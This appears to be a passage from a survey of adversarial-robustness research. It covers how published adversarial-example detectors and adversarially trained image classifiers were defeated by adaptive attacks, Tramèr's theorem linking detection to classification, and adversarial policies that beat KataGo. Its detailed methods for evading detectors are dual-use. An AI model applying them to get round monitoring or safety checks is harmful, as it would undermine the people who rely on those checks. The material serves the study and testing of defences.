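The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. The first perfect-knowledge attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. Carlini and Wagner blamed the failure on their formula, which combined numbers too different in size for the search to balance. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and looked for a picture that fooled all of them, which worked 98% of the time. The change needed in each picture rose by 80% on MNIST, where people might begin to notice it, and fivefold on CIFAR-10, where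 it remained invisible.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much. For the limited-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of Grosse's detector on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images got past the original detector 98% of the time. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them and may have missed details. However, they confirmed that several of the rebuilt detectors caught simple attacks about as well as the developers had reported.

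### Defences that hid the gradient

Developers responded by testing against stronger attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of these tried to classify altered pictures correctly rather than detect them, but the flaws in their tests matter for detectors too.

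The strong attacks follow the gradient in many small steps. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradient useless to these attacks, for example by including a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. One such defence, thermometer encoding, turned a brightness of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves these digits unchanged and occasionally flips one, so the gradient gives no direction. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of it.

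Other defences made random changes to each picture, so any single gradient reflected only one random draw. Attackers averaged the gradient over many draws to get around this. In very long calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously on its way back to the pixels. Attackers could skip the troublesome part when calculating the gradient, or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

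Seven of the nine defences had obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about them.

Some of the developers had misled themselves by testing with weak attacks. One group tested a randomised defence with a single gradient step. Another dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The developers of thermometer encoding missed a sign that their direct attack was faulty. In a version that also used adversarial training, images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full knowledge of the model, left it at 80%. More knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. A better direct attack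 cut accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

One of the seven was a detector that measured how a picture's nearest neighbours are spaced. Its developers attacked it with no limit on the size of the changes and never succeeded. This was another warning sign, because an attacker who can change everything should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of untouched pictures. The developers had said that they intended the method only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

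### Developers who attacked their own detectors

Almost no developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. That year, Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen defences, several of which were detectors.

Roth and colleagues added random noise to each picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted unusually. Standard attacks fail this test either because they stop as soon as the label changes, so a little noise changes it back, or because they continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture with a different label. Once they also accounted for the noise, the detection rate fell from a claimed 71% to zero, below the false-alarm rate on natural pictures.

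Hu and colleagues built a detector that combined a noise test with a count of how many steps it takes to change a picture's label. They tested it with an attack that tried to satisfy four goals at once, which is hard by following a gradient, and their code left out a standard part of the attack algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler method. They made a confident adversarial example and moved it in a straight line towards the original until it passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to zero and never triggered the detector.

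Yin and colleagues built a defence with a separate, adversarially trained detector for each label. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected it to resist attack. The developers' own attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors at once, but only the detector for the label the classifier gave could reject the picture. The attack therefore used part of its small allowance of changes on detectors that couldn't reject the picture. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Some robustness remained, but even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

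### Turning a detector into a classifier

The many failures of detectors raised the question of whether detection was any easier than classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two are closely linked. Here, a detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it gives x the right label and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Requiring the right label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

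The theorem starts with a detector that is robust at distance ε on all but a share β of pictures. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most β. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, answer with that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and answer with its label.
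3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose every input is a single number, and the only natural inputs are 0, which is a cat, and 10, which is a dog. The detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 "cat" and inputs from 9 to 11 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8, because moving the cat by up to 8 in either direction gives "cat" or a rejection, and moving the dog by as much gives "dog" or a rejection. The theorem then implies that a classifier robust at distance 4 exists.

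If an attacker moves the cat to 3.5, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from −0.5 to 7.5. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between −0.5 and 1, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, which is beyond the guaranteed distance, the classifier searches from 1 to 9. It finds one accepted cat and one accepted dog, so it could answer either.

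The proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on x, the detector was not robust on x either. Suppose the attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away, and the classifier answers wrongly. If the wrong label came from running the detector on x̂, the detector made a mistake within ε of x. If it came from an accepted input x' that the search found, then

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

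so the detector again made a mistake within ε of x. If the classifier had to guess, the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x itself, which a robust detector would have labelled correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A similar argument works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The detector can't accept a wrong label, because the point halfway between the original picture and the altered one would then need two labels at once. However, it also rejects natural pictures on which the classifier isn't robust. If computing time is unlimited, the advantage of detection over classification is therefore a factor of two in distance.

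### Checking published claims

The theorem allows a quick check of a detector by halving the distance at which its developer claims robustness and comparing the claim with the best known classifier at that halved distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any researchers had built, though none of the developers had reported such a classifier.

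For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that distance, 1.45, reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector with adaptive attacks and reported that it missed at most 19% of them. It raised false alarms on at most 20% of natural pictures, and the underlying classifier had a 5% error rate. Even if these errors never overlap, the reported rates would imply that at least 56% of pictures are safe at a distance of 4. The best classifier at half that distance reached 10%. Tramèr concluded that stronger attacks could probably break this detector.

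The check catches only implausibly good claims. Roth's noise detector passed because its implied accuracy was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. Tramèr also read the 14 developers' results as estimates of the worst case, although most of the developers had tested only static attacks. A developer who meant only to report how well a detector catches those attacks could fairly object to this reading.

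The theorem also does not prove that robust detectors are impossible. People presumably recognise slightly altered pictures without trouble, so robust classifiers should be possible too, and a surprising claim about a detector could be a real breakthrough.

The larger gap concerns computing time, because the classifier in the theorem has to search every input within ε/2. For a small CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 8 brightness steps, there are about 10²⁹³¹ candidates, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to find one the detector accepts. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is robust at half the distance. Tramèr's suspicion of the 12 detectors also depends on the assumption that unlimited computing time would not make robust classifiers much easier to build.

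Some evidence supports this assumption. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images used for training but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that more training data is needed. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and it needs extra computing time only when someone uses it. But Tramèr says it is unknown whether the assumption holds, and researchers have constructed artificial problems in which learning a robust classifier is possible but takes an impractical amount of computing.

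The proof also requires a distance that obeys the inequality above. Stickers are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not cover sticker attacks.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still use static tests. *VoteAlign* (2026) tests its detector on pictures optimised to fool only the classifier, not the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses three standard attacks and a fixed collection of adversarial pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), an "unseen" attack means a different published method from the one used to build the detector. This fairly tests whether the detector works only against the method used to build it, but all the methods may share a quirk that an adaptive attacker would remove.

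*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector against both static and adaptive attacks. The detector compares an image with many text descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was mostly about 0.98 to 0.99 against static attacks of the kind it was trained on, and between 0.90 and 0.98 when it was trained on one attack method and tested on the others. In a separate comparison, using adaptive attacks that also took the detector into account, its AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. The set-ups differed somewhat, so the adaptive attacks may not account for all of the drop.

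In *Learning to Verify*, the same two researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), built such attacks into a detector's training. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to judge whether the classifier's label is right. During training, an attacker repeatedly looks for pictures that fool both networks, and the verifier learns to recover their true labels. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold, which leads it to reject about 5% of natural pictures.

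On CIFAR-10, attackers who knew the whole system and could change each pixel by up to 8 steps got 57% of their successful adversarial examples past the verifier. That is a poor result for a security product, but four older types of detector, each facing an attack designed for it, let through 97% to 100% across three datasets. The improvement came almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks. In one run without that training, 99.8% got through, compared with 54% with it. Making the training attacks imitate the classifier's normal internal activity improved accuracy on natural pictures but weakened detection slightly.

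The verifier did much worse when the attacker had a limit on L2 distance instead, a kind of attack absent from its training. On CIFAR-10, 96% of those pictures got through. The comparison isn't quite even, because the L2 attacker could also make larger changes. The L2 limit was 3.0, while a CIFAR-10 picture that obeys the 8-step limit can be at most about 1.74 from the original. On STL-10, whose pictures are larger, the same L2 limit is relatively tighter, and only 38% got through.

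## Image classifiers trained against one kind of distortion

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier let through far more CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker was limited by L2 distance instead of by the change to each pixel. Ordinary classifiers hardened by adversarial training, the method behind the two defences whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not disprove, have a similar weakness. Developers who use this method define the threat exactly, as a mathematical set of permitted changes, but the set usually contains only one kind of distortion, and attackers can use others.

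### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out the standard form of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks, so they began by defining the set S of changes that an attacker may make to a picture. The developer then tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

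Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. The formula resembles the worst-case error but uses the loss instead of a count of mistakes, because the loss has a useful gradient.

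Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random permitted change to the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient and take a small step that increases the loss.
3. If the step breaks the limit, move back to the nearest permitted picture.
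4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train the model on the result with the correct label.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures to check whether it was missing much more damaging changes. The searches found different changes but ended with similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best models still classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while PGD can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to about zero.

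### Measuring the size of a change

The set S usually contains all changes up to a certain size, so the developer must choose how to measure size. Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The changes are 3, −4 and 0.

- The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any pixel, which is 4.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
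- The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs, which is 7.

Each limit permits some changes that another forbids. With an L∞ limit of 4, the attacker can change all three pixels by 4 but can't change any pixel by 7. With an L1 limit of 7, the attacker can change one pixel by 7 but can't change all three by 4, because that adds up to 12.

Researchers chose these distances because they are easy to compute with. Under an L∞ limit, the best small step is to change every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under an L2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient itself. It is also simple to bring an image back within the limit after a step. For L∞, the program cuts any pixel change that is too large down to the maximum allowed.

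Attackers have no reason to stay within these limits. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures this is a large change by any of the three measures. If a row of pixels with brightness 0, 255 and 0 moves one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0 and 255, so two of the three pixels have changed by the maximum amount.

### Attacks that were absent from training

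*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one who can make every change the developer trained against, and others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well adversarial training protects against changes it didn't cover. They trained 48 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, using eight kinds of attack at various strengths. Three limited the L∞, L2 or L1 distance from the original picture. The other five warped the picture, altered its compressed JPEG code, or added fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. In each case, the attacker used gradients to find the most damaging settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

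Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model M with the best that adversarial training could do against the same attack A:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy at attack strength εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy among models trained on that kind of attack. A score near 100 therefore means the model does about as well as those trained on the attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

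| Training | Accuracy on normal pictures (%) | L∞ score | L2 score | Average score on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 steps per pixel | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 steps | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, up to 32 steps | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, up to 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ up to 16 and L2 up to 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

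At first, training on L∞ attacks also helped against the other six types of attack. But when Kang and colleagues raised the training limit from 4 steps to 16, the L∞ score rose by 17 points and the average on the other six fell by about 5. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks, as most did, would have chosen the model trained at the higher limit despite its lower average on the other six. Training on both L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computing power of training on L2 attacks alone and raised the average by only 0.2 points.

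Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the paper under the same title, using 19 attacks and the full ImageNet collection. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, measures a classifier's average accuracy against eight of these attacks. ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 1.6% with normal training, 10.0% with L∞ training and 13.9% with L2 training.

DINOv2, a larger model pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest average accuracy, about 27%. An L∞-trained model averaged 25.8% but withstood different attacks. It kept 53% accuracy against the JPEG attack, compared with 14% for DINOv2, but only 8% against Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons, compared with 46% for DINOv2.

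### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some data no classifier can be robust to every kind of distortion at once, however it is trained.

In their model, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. If d is 10,000 and α is 2, η is 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

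An L∞ attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.04, can shift the mean of the sum from 200 to −200 while hardly affecting x₀. An L1 attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can flip x₀ but hardly affect the sum. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the L∞ attack and fails against the L1 attack. The reverse is true of a classifier that uses only the sum.

A classifier that uses both kinds of feature still has this problem. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features of inputs labelled +1, and an L1 attacker can flip x₀ in inputs labelled −1. The two attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, in which x₀ is +1 with probability p₀ and the weak features have mean −η. Any answer that is right under one attack is therefore wrong under the other, so the classifier's two error rates add up to 100% and average 50%, which is no better than guessing.

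Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to L∞ changes conflicts nearly as strongly with robustness to small rotations and shifts. They caution that the artificial data in their proofs is much simpler than real data. The conflict was milder in their experiments on real pictures, where classifiers trained against several attacks usually scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower than those trained against one.

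### Training on several distortions

The obvious way to widen a specification is to add more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against whichever attack, L∞ or L1, did more damage to each picture. It classified 61.1% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose either attack, compared with 16.4% for a classifier trained on L∞ alone. If defending against one attack did not make it harder to defend against the other, 66.2% would have been possible.

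Training against several attacks at once worked less well on MNIST, although its pictures are simpler. A classifier trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks learned to ignore faint changes in brightness. This stopped L∞ attacks, but it also hid the gradient from L1 and L2 attackers, an unintended effect known as obfuscated gradients. The classifier therefore looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks when it wasn't. Its accuracy was only about 50% against attacks that need no gradient.

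An attacker can also combine distortions. Another CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on L∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts, but not on combinations of the two. It kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one or the other. When the attacker could combine them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, allowing combinations reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

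Kaufmann and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, which learns what noise to add during training so that the classifier resists attacks measured by several distances. On the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, they reported that average accuracy rose from 21.4% to 51.1%. But they give 45.8% elsewhere for a similar network with plain L2 training, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

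### Training on changes that people would not notice

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to replace the list with a general rule that the attacker may make any change a person would not notice. There is no formula for what people notice, so they used an existing approximation called LPIPS. It runs the original and altered pictures through a neural network, rescales the network's internal activity at each layer, and measures the L2 distance between the two results.

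In a test of the approximation, people saw two pictures for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the pictures were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of "different" answers closely followed the LPIPS distance, with a correlation of 0.94. Distance in pixels predicted the answers less well.

They then trained classifiers on attacks with a limit on LPIPS distance. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. The "five attacks" are L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring, and a picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all five.

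| Training | Normal pictures | All five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best earlier result without training on any of the five attacks, which is good evidence that a better specification can help. However, the changes those attacks make fall almost entirely within the set that Laidlaw and colleagues had specified, so the attacks were unseen only in a limited sense. Within that set, Laidlaw and colleagues' own strongest attack still left only 2.4% of pictures correctly classified. The best step is much harder to compute under an LPIPS limit than under an L∞ limit, and they trained on a weaker version of the attack that needs less computation, which may explain part of the gap.

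The rule also leaves out visible changes that don't alter what the picture shows. Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training against their own attacks, which include visible ones such as the coloured polygons. It raised average accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 22.6% to 26.2%, and adding a penalty for variation in the network's higher layers raised it to 29.5%.

### Removing the limit altogether

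*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on distortion. Defenders would submit a model that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the model's full code and parameters and could submit any picture, including one made from scratch. The defence would be broken if the model labelled a picture "bicycle" when all the human judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird, or vice versa.

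A model that always abstained would be useless, so each entry had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, but they expected it to attract defences that worked against only those three. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) later described a separate contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*.

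The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest cover every distortion, including those nobody has thought of, because people judge the finished picture rather than how the attacker made it. Human judging does not work for adversarial training, which needs an enormous number of attacked pictures with known labels. If an attacker can change a picture in any way, a person has to look at each result to label it. A small L∞ limit avoids the need for new labels, which is why Goodfellow defended it as a research tool.

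### Whether the narrow test is worth passing

Researchers often justified studying small changes with the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues had found no real security problem that fits such changes. They replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some over. Gilmer and colleagues also saw little appeal in a classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

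Mądry and colleagues had called robustness to well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models, and had suggested research into better measures of similarity. An exact limit on the distortion also lets other people check a claim of robustness. Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences, under the limits their developers had chosen, with a standard set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that accuracy was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight.

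The narrow test is worth keeping for such checks, but training for it is harder to justify. Kang and colleagues found that training too hard on L∞ changes made classifiers more vulnerable to other attacks, and DINOv2 did best on ImageNet-UA despite having little resistance to L∞ attacks. It still scored only 27%, so neither approach had produced a secure classifier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

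The narrow specification is still common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers to compare with human categories, all trained with the same L∞ limit of 4 steps per pixel. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model for a range of attack strengths and tests it when the true strength is unknown. This relaxes the assumption about the size of the change but not its kind. *Generalist++* (2025) does better than earlier adversarial training on kinds of image damage absent from training, but that damage is random rather than optimised by an attacker.

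*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives a more direct test, with classifiers trained on one attack and tested on twelve, most of which come from ImageNet-UA. Some classifiers were also trained with an extra penalty term meant to make robustness carry over to other attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the classifier got it right under all twelve attacks.

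| Training attack | Against that attack | Against L∞ | Average of twelve | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| L2, with penalty | 81.9 | 22.1 | 50.4 | 3.0 |
| Warping | 69.8 | 1.5 | 45.3 | 1.0 |
| Warping, with penalty | 68.3 | 9.4 | 51.8 | 5.2 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 85.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

The L2-trained classifier does well against the attack it was trained against and passably on average, but an attacker who can try all twelve attacks succeeds on 99.5% of pictures. The penalty raises the averages by several points but still leaves at least 94% of pictures open to some attack. These figures can't be compared directly with Laidlaw and colleagues' 32.5%, because adding attacks to a test can lower the share of pictures that survive them all but never raise it.

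The same pattern appears in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD slightly changes every pixel in an image of a program, which doesn't produce malware that an attacker could run. MalGuise makes a few changes to the program itself and keeps it working. Detectors trained on MalGuise gained no protection against PGD, and detectors trained on PGD did not become consistently better against MalGuise, even with a larger limit on the changes.

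## A Go program retrained against the attack that beat it

The rules of the board game Go define the threat to a Go program exactly, because an attacker may play any legal move and the harm is losing the game. If a program keeps losing to attackers after its developers have retrained it, the training must have failed to cover something. When a hardened image classifier fails, the fault may instead lie with the list of distortions its developers trained it on. Researchers have studied such repeated losses in KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, which plays far better than any human.

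### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

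In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but had no access to its parameters. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An ordinary Go program chooses moves as if its opponent played the way it does, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker played at random at first, so Wang and colleagues trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

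A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained on, and won 99.9% of games. Human players usually remove hopeless stones before counting, so they might have scored these games differently. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it exploited a weakness unrelated to scoring.

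The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it doesn't. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring. Researchers call this a cyclic attack.

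The cyclic attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, which was 14% of the computing used for KataGo by Wang and colleagues' estimate and 10% by a later one. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

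In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It learned a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

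### Three defences and their new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against both the original attacker and newly trained ones. No program plays Go perfectly, and a better player can always win, so they first had to define "robust". They wanted a program that does not lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid, and that takes a lot of compute to train an attacker against. More speculatively, they wanted extra search to correct the program's mistakes efficiently.

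The first defence was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions. Its developer kept adding new kinds of ring, until a few tenths of a percent of training games started from such positions. The December 2023 version resisted the original attacker but lost to two new ones. One used another cyclic attack, and the other used a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so the attacker saves a group that would otherwise have been captured.

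In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which made larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits. Training it from an older cyclic attacker took only 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computing used to train that version of KataGo.

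For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated attack and retraining for nine rounds. This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the program trained against an opponent instead of altered pictures. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. With enough search, the program learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and it still beat the earlier ones. It became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version, but remained well above human level.

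The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. It learned only from its own games and beat professional players in two games out of three. The original attacker, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker did much better.

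The table gives the percentage of games that new attackers won at three levels of search. The last column compares total training compute, including the compute used to train any earlier networks that an attacker or program started from. A dash means Tseng and colleagues gave no exact figure.

| Defence | New attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing as % of program's |
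|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – | 6 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, large rings | – | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | "Atari" | 81 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Nine rounds | "Stall" | 91 | 5 | – | 9 |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | – | – | 78 | 467 |

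The program never trained against the ninth-round attacker, and the "atari" and "stall" attackers trained separately from the nine rounds. All three used cyclic attacks. The attacker that beat the transformer program took more compute to train than the program did, so that result shows the weakness exists in a different kind of network but not that exploiting it takes little compute. Most of the attacker's compute went into training the original attacker, and retraining it took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.

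None of the defended programs met the first standard either. An amateur could stop nearly all the cyclic attacks by capturing the inner group in time, and the gift attack by not offering the gift.

### Why nine rounds were not enough

Repeated retraining did not converge, meaning that attackers kept finding new ways to win. Games from all the earlier rounds stayed in the program's training data, so it did not fail by forgetting old attacks while learning to stop new ones.

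Training the attackers was the bottleneck. Over nine rounds it took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent on retraining the program. Progress slowed from the fifth round, and Tseng and colleagues stopped training several attackers early to save computing. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against programs using 16 or more search visits, so the program may have learned little from being retrained against them. In the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker for longer, and it beat every earlier version of the program, even when those versions used a lot of search. This suggests that the programs from the middle rounds had been vulnerable all along and that their attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

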